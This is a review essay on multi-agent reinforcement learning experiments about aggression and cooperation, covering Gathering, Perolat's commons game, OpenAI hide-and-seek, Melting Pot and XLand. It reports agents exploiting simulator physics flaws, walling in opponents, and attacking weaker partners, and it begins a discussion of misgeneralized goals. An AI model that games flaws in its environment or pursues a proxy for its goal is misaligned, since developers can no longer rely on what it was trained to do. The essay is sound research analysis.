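In Gathering, where most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, fear that the other agent would shoot was enough reason to shoot. Two agents that both shot typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which an agent that never shot did not get.

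The researchers used the same procedure for Wolfpack, taking cooperative policies from worlds with a large capture radius and a high joint reward. They found Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken. In Chicken, greed is a reason to defect but fear is not.

Both games can thus produce the same kind of table, although a larger network has opposite effects in them. The table treats a whole policy as one choice that an agent makes before the game, as if every policy were equally easy to adopt. A developer can use it to see that shooting would increase an agent's reward, given the policies in the sample, but not to find out how large a network has to be before it learns to shoot.

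### The objection that the agents had a gun

In *Artificial intelligence*, a column for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Mike Loukides (2017) argued that the experiment shows "nothing at all", because researchers had put agents into a game that allows shooting, and the agents shot. He wrote that nobody should expect a program to work out for itself that it ought not to shoot, and that anyone who dislikes the result should build software that can't.

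The mere fact that agents fired a beam their designers had given them does not show that AI is aggressive by nature. It is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about agents trained on something else.

But the agents had the same beam in every version of the game, so their greater use of it in some versions must be explained by something that varied, such as the supply of apples or the length of removal. No one could have predicted the effect of network size from the rules, either. Loukides himself concluded from the research that a computer would shoot only if shooting was part of an efficient strategy for winning. The comparison between plentiful and scarce worlds suggests something close to this. The finding is useful to developers because it means they can reduce shooting by making it less efficient.

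Other press coverage made the opposite mistake of treating the agents' behaviour as emotional. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* compared the agents to a person who forgets decorum as the competition closes in, and asked what it means for AI to mimic emotional responses. The agents fired more often when apples were scarce because their estimates of return favoured it, not because they were stressed. Leibo and colleagues pointed out that such simple agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to the factors psychologists use to explain human cooperation.

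Quartz also reported that the game was played for 40 million rounds, but it was 40 million steps, a thousandth as much play. It also described the agents with larger networks as more intelligent. The researchers partly invited this by writing that one may interpret network size as "cognitive capacity", but they changed the number of units in the hidden layers. The article did report that the same change produced more cooperation in Wolfpack.

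### When shooting protected the apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of taking the gun away, as developers are advised to do. They compared agents with and without the gun in a game where agents can destroy the supply of apples by picking too many.

An apple in this game grows back only if other apples are close by. With more than four apples within two squares, an empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing a new one. With one or two apples nearby, the chance is 1%. With none it is zero, so a patch that agents have picked clean stays bare until the game ends. The group does better if everyone holds back, even though each agent gains by picking fast.

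As in Gathering, the agents learned independently with deep Q-networks and could fire a similar beam. A single hit removed a player for 25 steps but did not directly change the reward of either the shooter or the target. Perolat and colleagues used four measures for the group as a whole: efficiency (how many apples the agents collected), equality (how evenly the apples were distributed), sustainability (how late in the game, on average, agents collected them) and peace (how much of the time agents were in play).

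In the first of three training phases, which lasted roughly 900 games, the agents wandered and learned to move towards apples. They got nothing from firing and soon learned not to fire. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group collected nearly as many as it ever would.

Then the agents became so good at picking apples that they stripped the map by about the middle of each game. All of them ended up worse off, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

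After about 1,500 games, the agents began to shoot. At first they fired when apples were very scarce and a hit kept a rival from taking the last ones, but later they also fired when there were more apples. Peace declined steadily, yet efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. Because some agents were always out of the game, the rest picked apples more slowly than the apples grew back.

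When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam and trained the agents again, final sustainability was considerably lower, and agents often used up the apples before the game ended. This is a controlled comparison, so removing the beam probably caused the difference.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could shoot. It learned to occupy a small part of the map, drive the others out and harvest at a rate that kept the apples growing. The other eleven exhausted the apples on the rest of the map. The armed agent collected more apples than they did, although it covered less ground. It could leave apples unpicked because no other agent would take them.

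Removing every means of attack can also remove a means of enforcement. If a developer deletes the beam from this game, the agents become peaceful but use up the resource. In Gathering, by contrast, each apple returns after a fixed time however many others are left, so removing a player never protects the supply. Whether the beam is useful or pure waste therefore depends on how the resource grows.

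The agents shot to get more apples for themselves. They had no rule against overpicking to enforce, and the benefit to the group was a side effect. In comparisons of groups with different numbers of shooters late in training, an agent did better by shooting, whatever the others did, but the group's average was highest when seven agents did not shoot. Left to their own incentives, the agents would shoot more than was good for the group, so these results do not support arming all of them.

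Some agents also benefited more than others. On maps with walled regions, where one agent could guard a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep the others out took most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded on one such map, but on another, where apples grew faster in one region than in the rest, the others never caught up. When the researchers added entrances or removed the walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

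A designer who wants the benefit without the shooting has other options, such as limiting how many apples each agent may pick or how many agents may enter a patch, but the experiment did not test these. It shows that a developer should check whether a weapon benefits the group before removing it.

### Hide-and-seek, where agents had no gun

To take away weapons, a developer also has to know which objects could serve as weapons. In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents that had nothing to shoot with but could move, grab nearby objects and lock them in place.

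The agents played hide-and-seek, with one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in a simulated arena with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. At each later step, every hider received +1 if no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise, and every seeker received the opposite. No reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

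This objective is purely competitive, and over hundreds of millions of games of self-play, each team's new strategy created a problem for the other:

| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
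| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and the others from the paper. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the final stage. If they had stopped at 200 million games, they would have seen no sign that agents could ride on boxes, even though the rules and the reward would have been the same. A test for unwanted strategies can therefore miss ones that may appear with more training.

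The amount of play in each training update also mattered. The default run learned from 64,000 short stretches of play at a time. In runs that used 16,000 or 8,000, hiders never reached the stage of locking the ramps. Simpler worlds also produced fewer strategies. With one agent per team and no walls, the agents went through two stages instead of six. A small version of a game, trained with little compute, may therefore look safer than the full one.

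#### Exploits and repairs

Agents could ride on boxes because of a gap in the simulator. They moved by applying a force to themselves, and they could do this even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore move the box along with itself.

The agents found other gaps. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's list, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, and others used flaws in the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area. An OpenAI post quoted by Tech Monitor (2019) describes how seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle and launch themselves upwards.

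To discourage agents from running away, the designers took 10 points from any that went too far outside the arena, ten times what a hider could earn in a step. In a simpler version of the game, agents also lost reward for taking objects outside. The designers left box riding in the game, and the hiders eventually learned to prevent it by locking the boxes. Baker and colleagues did not claim a general solution, and named the design of worlds without such unwanted behaviour as a direction for future research.

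A penalty for leaving the arena is easy to write because leaving is easy to detect, but someone first has to notice what the agents are doing. The exploits in hide-and-seek were visible in videos of the games, but exploits might go unnoticed for longer in a larger world with less to look at.

#### Trapping the seekers

One variant of the game is closer to an attack. Baker and colleagues put 50 pieces of food in the middle of a walled arena with three hiders, two seekers and seven long boxes. The seekers earned 3 points for each piece they collected, and the hiders lost 3. Hiding no longer earned points. As before, only the hiders could move during the first part of the game.

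The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and brought up a box once the other two were out of the way. They also learned to use two boxes so the seekers could not escape.

This counts as aggression here because it takes the other team out of play. Baker and colleagues wrote that it surprised them completely. The boxes were building material, and the rule that kept the seekers still was there to give the hiders time to prepare, but together they let the hiders disable the seekers as effectively as a weapon would have.

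The designers could stop this trick by making seekers impossible to push during the preparation phase. But the hiders would still lose points for every piece of food the seekers reached, so they would still gain by disabling the seekers some other way. I think the best answer to the advice about guns is that developers can remove objects they recognise as weapons, but agents with a competitive objective may find a use for objects that nobody thought of as weapons.

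The result is weak evidence about causes, though, because the variant differed from ordinary hide-and-seek in its reward, its walls and its number of objects, and the comparison can't show which of these produced the trap. The main experiment has a similar limit. Baker and colleagues varied the size of the updates and the variety of the worlds, but did not compare competitive with uncompetitive rewards while keeping everything else equal. The hide-and-seek experiments show clearly that such strategies can develop, but provide less evidence about when they will.

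### What later test suites add

These experiments date from 2017 and 2019, and their agents were small by current standards. Researchers still use the games. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which language models write policies as programs, uses a version of Gathering where two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. It scores the results on the four measures from Perolat and colleagues, but it does not repeat the original comparisons of apple supply or network size.

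SocialJax, a collection of nine test games by Guo and colleagues, doesn't repeat them either, since it includes neither Gathering nor Wolfpack. The nearest games are three versions of Commons Harvest, which descend from the shared-resource game. In the first, agents can pick apples anywhere on an open map. In the second, the apples are in two rooms with one entrance each, which a single agent can defend with a beam. In the third, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to guard it together.

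The results confirm that agents trained on their own rewards ruin a shared supply. In all three versions, these agents had returns of about 70, roughly a fifth or less of what agents achieved when they all received the group's reward.

The SocialJax results do not show the recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw once the shooting began, even in the version with rooms that an agent can defend. Several differences could explain this. Apples grow back more slowly in SocialJax: the chance per step is 0.1% with one apple nearby and 2.5% with five or more, compared with 1% and 10% in the earlier game. The groups also had seven agents instead of twelve, and they learned by a different method. Whatever the reason, a developer can't rely on selfish agents with a beam to protect a resource.

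SocialJax supports the idea that walls limit the damage. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on the group's reward with agents trained on their own reward. On the open map, one selfish agent was enough to cut everyone's returns severely, because it picked the last apple in a patch and the patch never recovered. With two rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do this, since an agent that had emptied the first room still had to find its way into the second.

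None of this measures aggression directly. For Commons Harvest, SocialJax counts the apples left on the map, so an agent that guards a room by shooting and an agent that picks fewer apples can get the same score. To measure how often agents attack, researchers have to add a count of hits.

The suite's main contribution may be speed. Guo and colleagues report that training is at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot 2.0, an earlier suite of social games, on the same hardware. For a simple game, a billion steps take less than three hours, and that is 25 times as many steps as each agent in Gathering trained for. At that speed, researchers could repeat the comparison of network sizes with many more sizes and many runs of each.

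## Controlled experiments: giving agents a stake in others' outcomes

A Gathering agent loses nothing when its rival drops out of the game, because its reward counts only its own apples. Developers can change this by making each agent's training reward depend partly on how well the others do. Researchers, most of them at DeepMind, have tested several ways of doing this, mainly in games about shared resources.

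### Adding other agents' rewards

The simplest way is a weighted sum:

U = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the other agents

Training then raises the total of U. At s = 1 the agent is selfish. In a game with n agents, s = 1/n makes everyone's apples count equally, so all agents in effect receive a common reward. For values in between, Guo and colleagues describe an exchange in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and distributes the rest equally among the others.

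In the invented apple world with 1.2 apples per step, two agents that share get 18 apples each, while an agent that attacks a peaceful rival gets 25 and the rival gets 5. At s = 0.6, sharing is worth 18 to an agent and attacking is worth 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17, so the agent does better to share.

The same weight also removes the reason for self-defence. If the rival attacks, the agent gets 5 apples by staying peaceful and an average of 12.5 by fighting back. But the rival's apples count too, so at s = 0.6 staying peaceful is worth 13 and fighting back is worth 12.5. In this world, only an agent with s between 0.625 and 0.65 would leave a peaceful rival alone and still resist an attacker.

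A weighted sum doesn't help in a pure contest. If the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, then at s = 0.75 winning is worth 0.5 and losing −0.5. The rewards are smaller, but the agent is still rewarded for winning by any means. At s = 0.5 every result is worth 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from. A developer of a racing agent would have to base the shared reward on something other than victory, such as the time each car spends on the track.

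### Reward for work that others do

A common reward also makes learning harder. Suppose five agents split all apples equally, and four of them pick one apple per step while the fifth stands still. The idle agent receives 0.8 apples per step. It would receive 1 if it joined in, but it may never learn this, because its reward rises as the other four improve and the learning update reinforces whatever it was doing at the time.

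Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) note in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that it gets worse as the group grows, and that agents trained on a group reward overfit to the results of the particular agents they trained with.

A total also doesn't depend on who gets the apples. In the invented world, with only 0.5 apples per step, a one-sided attack wastes no apples, so two agents with a common reward would have no reason to prefer sharing.

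### Penalties for inequality

Hughes and colleagues took their alternative from a model that economists use to explain why people in laboratory games turn down unequal gains. An agent with reward rᵢ in a group of N receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents. The first penalty, weighted by α, is for having less than others, and the second, weighted by β, is for having more. The researchers compare them to envy and guilt, though in the program they are only two subtractions.

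If three agents have returns of 10, 4 and 1, the first is ahead of the others by 6 and 9, an average of 7.5, so it loses 7.5β.

| Return | Penalty for having less | Penalty for having more | U if α = 1 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7.5β | 6.25 |
| 4 | 3α | 1.5β | 0.25 |
| 1 | 6α | 0 | −5 |

The agent with 10 now gains 0.25 whenever either of the others gets another apple. This gives it a reason to help them, but not always enough reason to leave their apples alone. If it takes an apple from the last agent, it earns 1 point and its penalty grows by 0.75, so it still gains 0.25. It would lose by taking the apple only if β were above two thirds.

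The penalty for having less gives an agent a reason to attack whoever is ahead, because it can reduce the penalty by pulling others down as well as by catching up. Suppose that only this penalty applies, and that the agent with a return of 1 can pay 1 point to fine another agent 50. If it fines the leader, the returns become −40, 4 and 0, and its own U rises from −5 to −2. A selfish agent would only lose a point by doing this.

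In a game with many steps, agents seldom earn rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of reward that fade over time. This makes the weights hard to interpret. If the totals faded by a tenth per step, a lead of one apple would add up to about 10 over time, and a β of 0.05 would reduce the leader's reward by about half an apple. The researchers got their strongest results with that β and an α of 5.

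### Cleanup and Harvest

They tested each penalty in two five-agent games. In both, an agent earns 1 point per apple and can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. The river starts out too dirty for any apples to grow, and waste keeps collecting in it. An agent has to leave the field to clean the river, but each agent earns more by staying among the apples while others clean.

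Harvest resembles the shared-apple game of Perolat and colleagues, where picking too fast leaves patches bare, but in Harvest a hit takes points from the target instead of removing it from play.

Selfish agents failed in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had the penalty for having more than others, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's return was high. The penalty for having less than others didn't help. In Harvest, the penalty for having more helped a little, and the penalty for having less helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined those that picked too much.

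Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. In Cleanup, an agent with more than the others can shrink its penalty fastest by cleaning, since this grows apples for them to eat. Fining an agent that doesn't clean may make it try something else, but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents must refrain from overpicking. An agent's lead over the others depends on the rapidly changing arrangement of apples, so the penalty for having more is a noisy signal of overpicking. A fine, by contrast, comes when and where the overpicking happens.

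A test of timing showed that delaying the penalties removed their benefit. Selfish agents struggle in these games partly because the damage from overpicking appears long after they pick the apples. Immediate penalties lower an agent's reward at the time it overpicks.

Harvest is a discouraging example for a developer who wants less aggression, because the group kept its apples growing but lost huge amounts of reward to fines. A smaller test by the same researchers isolates the motive. Two players sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player has a button that destroys whatever the richer one has not yet collected. Pressing it earns nothing. Selfish agents did not press it, but agents penalized for having less did. In a companion game, agents penalized for having more used a button that gave away their own apples.

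### Foresight without regard for others

If the penalties help mainly by giving agents an early signal of a distant loss, an agent that could predict that loss should not need them. Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023) report a result of this kind in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two selfish agents on a map with a single patch of apples, with a method in which each agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue. These agents waited beside the last apple until others had grown back. Selfish agents trained equally long with two methods that use no world model kept stripping the patch.

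The agents with world models had also learned to attack. Each had a beam that temporarily removed the other, leaving more apples for the agent that fired and no one to shoot back. The researchers could turn the models' predictions into pictures, and when the other agent was near, the predicted future included shooting it.

The evidence is limited to one small map and a qualitative reading of a few pictures. Still, it separates preserving the apples from sparing a rival, which Harvest mixes together. A selfish agent can learn the foresight needed to preserve the apples, but an agent will spare a rival only if its reward takes the rival's loss into account.

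### A target for the split

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed another idea from psychology, called social value orientation. It describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others, and expresses the preference as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

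An agent that takes everything has an angle of 0°, an equal split gives 45°, and an agent that leaves everything to others has 90°. The three agents above, with 10, 4 and 1, have angles of about 14°, 54° and 82°. Each agent gets a target angle and loses reward in proportion to its distance from it:

U = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

With a target of 45°, the agents with 10 and 1 miss by 31° and 37°, so this formula too penalises both having more and having less. The angle doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so two agents with 1 apple each are as close to the target as two with 100 each. Only the first term rewards them for collecting more apples.

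The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each game of Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around an average. Equality in the table is 1 if all agents get the same amount and 0 if one agent gets everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch: group return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group return | Cleanup: equality |
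|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The selfish populations fined each other constantly at first but soon stopped, since an agent loses a point by issuing a fine and gains nothing. They became peaceful but did not learn to clean the river or to spare the last apple in a patch. Giving every agent a target of 45° made little difference.

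Uniform populations with a target of 90° collected far more, but very unequally. Some agents have to take the reward even when every agent is meant to leave it to others, so most settled into supporting the group and a few specialised in eating the apples. Agents kept these roles however the group around them changed, which is a bad sign for an agent that will have to play with strangers.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. In both games, the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones. But no uniform population had a target of 60° or 75°, so the mixed population around 75° may have done well because of its high average target rather than its diversity. At 45°, where both kinds exist, the mixed populations did only slightly better, by less than the usual variation between populations. A more direct test compares mixed populations with wider and narrower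 spreads of targets. A wider spread went with a slightly higher median return in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but there was no clear effect in Cleanup.

The evidence that the target changes behaviour is better. In one successful population from each game, agents with higher targets left more last apples uneaten, kept further away from others, cleaned more and went to clean while apples were still in view. They were still somewhat more selfish than their targets specified.

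### Whose reward the agent can see

All of these methods need the other agents' rewards, which are easy to get during training if one developer runs the whole simulation. Hughes and colleagues also show each agent everyone's running reward totals while it plays, so a policy that has come to rely on those totals would still need them after release. McKee and colleagues use the others' rewards only to compute the training signal, and their policies work from the agent's own view of the map.

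Human partners have no reward signal that an agent can read. A game's points are a rough substitute, because a player may prefer a close race to an easy win, or may be playing to talk to friends. An agent rewarded when such a player scores could let them win when they don't want it to.

An agent's partners also may not have the same stake in its outcomes. In Cleanup, penalizing agents for having more than others worked only when the penalty applied to a large part of the group, and Hughes and colleagues describe their agents as "quite exploitable". An agent that cleans whenever others have less will keep cleaning for a partner that never cleans.

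### Melting Pot: playing with strangers

Agents that train together learn each other's habits, so a good result among them may not carry over to other partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a set of tests for this problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Developers may train their agents for as long as they like in a world with a particular map, objects and rules. The test then puts the agents in the same world with unfamiliar partners and doesn't let them learn any further.

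The first version had 21 worlds and more than 80 tests. The partners were also trained agents. Their designers rewarded them for particular behaviours, such as cleaning, and sometimes used a short program to combine several. One partner in Clean Up (a later form of Cleanup) cleans only while others do.

Some tests place a few of the developer's agents among a majority of unfamiliar agents to see whether they can fit in. Others place a few unfamiliar agents among the developer's agents to see whether cooperation survives. A third kind fills the world with copies of a single agent, which exposes agents that specialize in one role. For example, if every copy only eats apples, none of them cleans the river.

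The researchers trained agents with three learning methods. They used each method once with individual rewards and once with a common reward, except in purely competitive worlds, where the average reward is always zero. Agents with a common reward did worse overall. In the Stag Hunt world and another coordination game, some of them did as well as selfish agents during training but scored not far above random play in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators, so partners that defected could exploit them.

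Clean Up was the exception, because only agents with a common reward learned to do much better than random play there. Both results come from one training run per method and world, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. The larger pattern is still plausible because it follows from what the agents encountered in training.

The main score can mislead about aggression because it measures how much the tested agents earn. An agent that lets others exploit it scores badly even if it harms no one. Leibo and colleagues also found that the strangers earned more, on average, alongside agents trained on a common reward. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry worlds, where those agents had failed to learn the task. A developer who mainly wants to protect other players would care more about the strangers' earnings.

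### Practising with mixed partners

If agents fail with defectors because they never met any in training, developers could train them with more varied partners. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) created such partners by varying agents' social preferences in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They defined these preferences with a weighted sum, own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ, in which a negative angle makes an agent gain when others lose. At −45°, the sum is proportional to the difference between the agent's reward and the others' average, the competitive objective that made attacks worthwhile even in the plentiful apple world.

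For three two-player games, the researchers trained partners with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, whose behavior ranged from mostly defecting to mostly cooperative. For a game about mushrooms that benefit either the eater or the group, they added a fifth partner with an angle of 90°. They then trained a new, selfish agent with these partners and tested it with unfamiliar agents from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version of the suite. In the table of test scores, the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1.

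| Game | Trained with mixed partners | Trained with selfish partners | Selfish agent without the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Mushrooms | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

These differences are small, and half are in the wrong direction. The agents' behaviour is more informative than their scores. In Stag Hunt, the agent that had practised with mixed partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while the one that had practised with selfish partners always defected.

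In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both always defected. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, while against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The practice partners either cooperated or defected regardless of what the agent did, so defection was the best reply to all of them. A partner that copies the agent's last move would have changed this, because over ten rounds constant cooperation would earn 30 points and constant defection 14. A selfish agent surrounded by unconditional cooperators learns to exploit them, so a developer who wants it to show restraint has to include partners that respond to its moves.

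An agent might also consider how its partner learns. If every hit teaches the partner to shoot more, an attack that helps the agent now will leave it with fewer apples later, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back. Hughes and colleagues' agents don't predict how their partners will learn, which is one reason the method is easy to apply to larger groups. Work on adapting to other agents continues in the same environments. For example, *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses Stag Hunt, Chicken, Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma to train and test agents with pre-trained teammates.

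### The public contest

More than 600 people took part in a public contest in 2023 to build agents for four Melting Pot worlds, each with 7 to 16 players (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). In the final, 23 teams faced 51 tests with partners they had not been able to inspect, and 8 teams beat the best earlier baseline agent.

Not all of the successful entries had learned to cooperate. Trivedi and colleagues list hard-coded rules among the solutions that beat the baseline, along with reward shaping and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning. The teams also had a ten-day practice round in which they received scores on 12 of the 51 tests used in the final and could then change their entries.

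In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what the scores measured. They labelled each test with the cooperative abilities it seemed to require, then used a statistical model to estimate each entry's level of each ability from the results. The top entries tended to do well in tests that required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to the particular worlds. The estimates depend on how accurate the labels are, and Tešić and colleagues want to refine them.

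The ranking also counted only what a team's own agents earned, so a studio that chose a top-ranked agent on this basis could get one that earns a lot at the expense of the strangers it plays with. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares those earnings with the strangers' returns and supports using other measures as well. The question of what to measure now also arises for agents built on language models, which *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests with unfamiliar partners in a similar contest.

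## Experiments with many worlds: what variety in training does and does not fix

An agent that trains in a single game can do well with a single habit. If attacking always works in that game, the agent doesn't get the experience it needs to learn when to hold back. Developers can vary not only the agent's partners but also the map, the objects and the goal from one game to the next.

Training an agent on varied games can break a habit that was rewarded only because the games were all alike, but the agent still has an incentive to attack in games where attacking raises its reward.

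### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that DeepMind trained in XLand, a simulated 3D environment where a program generates both the worlds and the games. Each task combines a world (its terrain, objects and starting positions), a game that gives each player a goal, and one or two co-players that follow their own policies.

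Each goal combines simple relations, such as being near something, holding it, seeing it or standing on it. One player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere, and another's to stay out of the first player's sight. A player earns 1 point for every step in which its goal is met, and a game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent receives its goal and a picture of what is in front of it. It doesn't see the other players' goals. It doesn't see its own reward either, so it has to work out from the picture whether it is scoring.

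Each player also carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object in place for 5 seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player from the world for 3 seconds, and then it reappears where it started. As with the beam in Gathering, a tag does not directly change anyone's reward.

Stooke and colleagues measure how competitive a game is by taking the possible combinations of relations that reward at least one player and calculating the share that does not reward everyone. Hide-and-seek scores 1, because hider and seeker can never earn points at the same time. A game in which both players have the same goal scores 0. However, the measure counts unequal results, which can occur without conflict. If one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to stand near a yellow pyramid, neither hinders the other. The game still scores two thirds, because only one of the three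 combinations that reward someone rewards both.

Most generated tasks would teach an agent little, because it would either score without trying or never score at all. A filter therefore checks each proposed task before training. The agent plays the task ten times, as does a control policy that acts at random, and the task passes if three conditions hold:

- The agent seldom gets a high score.
- The agent usually does clearly better than the random policy.
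- The random policy does badly.

Under one of the paper's example settings, a task is too easy if the agent earns more than 450 of the 900 points in any of its ten games. Under another setting, a task is too hard unless the agent beats the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten games. The thresholds shift during training because weaker agents in the population copy the settings of stronger ones with small changes. When the researchers removed only the filter, the agents' performance on their weaker games fell by about 65%.

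Training ran through five generations, and the best agent of each became a teacher and a co-player for the next. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps, 5,000 times as many as an agent in Gathering.

The final agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could have solved. It could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had kept out of training. But on a set of hand-made games, it earned only about 39% of the highest conceivable reward. Another 30 minutes of training on each game raised this to 77%, whereas agents trained from scratch for the same time mostly earned nothing.

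### Aggression that depends on the goal

An invented example shows why mixed goals should make an agent selective. In some games, the agent scores by holding the only sphere, and a rival wants it too. In the others, it scores by standing near its co-player. Suppose that tagging the other player gains the agent 20 points in a rival game and costs it 20 points in a cooperative one. (Three seconds is about 22 steps, so this is a realistic size.)

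| Share of cooperative games | Average gain if the agent always tags | Average gain if it tags only rivals | Benefit of reading the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 19.96 | 19.98 | 0.02 |

When training mixes rival and cooperative games evenly, an agent that ignores its goal gains nothing from tagging, so training favours an agent that reads its goal first. But that agent still attacks in every rival game, as an agent trained only on rival games would. If cooperative games are rare, an agent gains little from reading its goal.

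An XLand experiment supports part of this account. Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through 500 games, and it did almost exactly as well as when its memory was reset and it started with the new goal. So the agent does use the goal it is given. The co-players stood still, so the test does not show whom the agent attacks. The researchers also did not train a comparison group on competitive games alone, which would have shown how much the mixture of goals mattered.

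The agent used the tagging gadget more crudely than in the invented example. It tagged players who were holding an object related to its own goal, whatever they intended to do with it. An agent that needs a cube on the red floor might therefore remove a rival who is stealing the cube, but also a partner who is carrying it to the red floor. The agent can't see other players' goals, so it would have to infer from a player's movements whether that player is a rival or a partner.

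The researchers ran two further tests for restraint. They saved 13 versions of the final agent at different points in training and had every version play every other in 1,000 worlds. In the first test, the agent could use either of two spheres, and its co-player wanted one of them. Later versions more often chose the sphere that caused no conflict, although this did not necessarily earn them more. In the second test, a variant of the game Chicken, later versions cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate versions from early in training.

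Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a weak partner because it requires two capable players. Weak partners may also just be easier to exploit. Either way, the result is a warning for game studios. Many human players will be weaker than the agent, and an agent that cooperates with its equals may still act aggressively toward beginners.

As an unintended side effect, the tasks that passed the filter from the third generation on involved stronger opponents and more competitive games. The generator proposed games evenly across levels of competitiveness, but those still hard enough for the agent to learn from increasingly involved a capable rival. A developer who selects training tasks only by difficulty may therefore give an agent more and more practice in rivalry. Fixing the share of cooperative games would prevent this, but might make the agent less skilled.

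Training in varied worlds also doesn't show an agent what happens when a feature shared by all those worlds changes. Every training world in XLand had a way out of every hollow, and when the researchers put the agent next to a chasm with no exit, it fell in and stayed there. Similarly, players tagged with the gadget always came back after 3 seconds, so an agent with this training has no experience of a world in which removing somebody lasts longer or does more damage.

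### The coin at the end of the level

XLand agents receive their goal as an input. Many other agents receive only a reward, and what they learn to pursue depends on what led to reward in training. If pursuing either of two goals would have earned the same reward throughout training, the agent may learn the wrong one.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A program generates the levels, so the obstacles differ each time, but the character always starts at the far left and the coin always lies at the far right. The agent earns reward only by collecting the coin.

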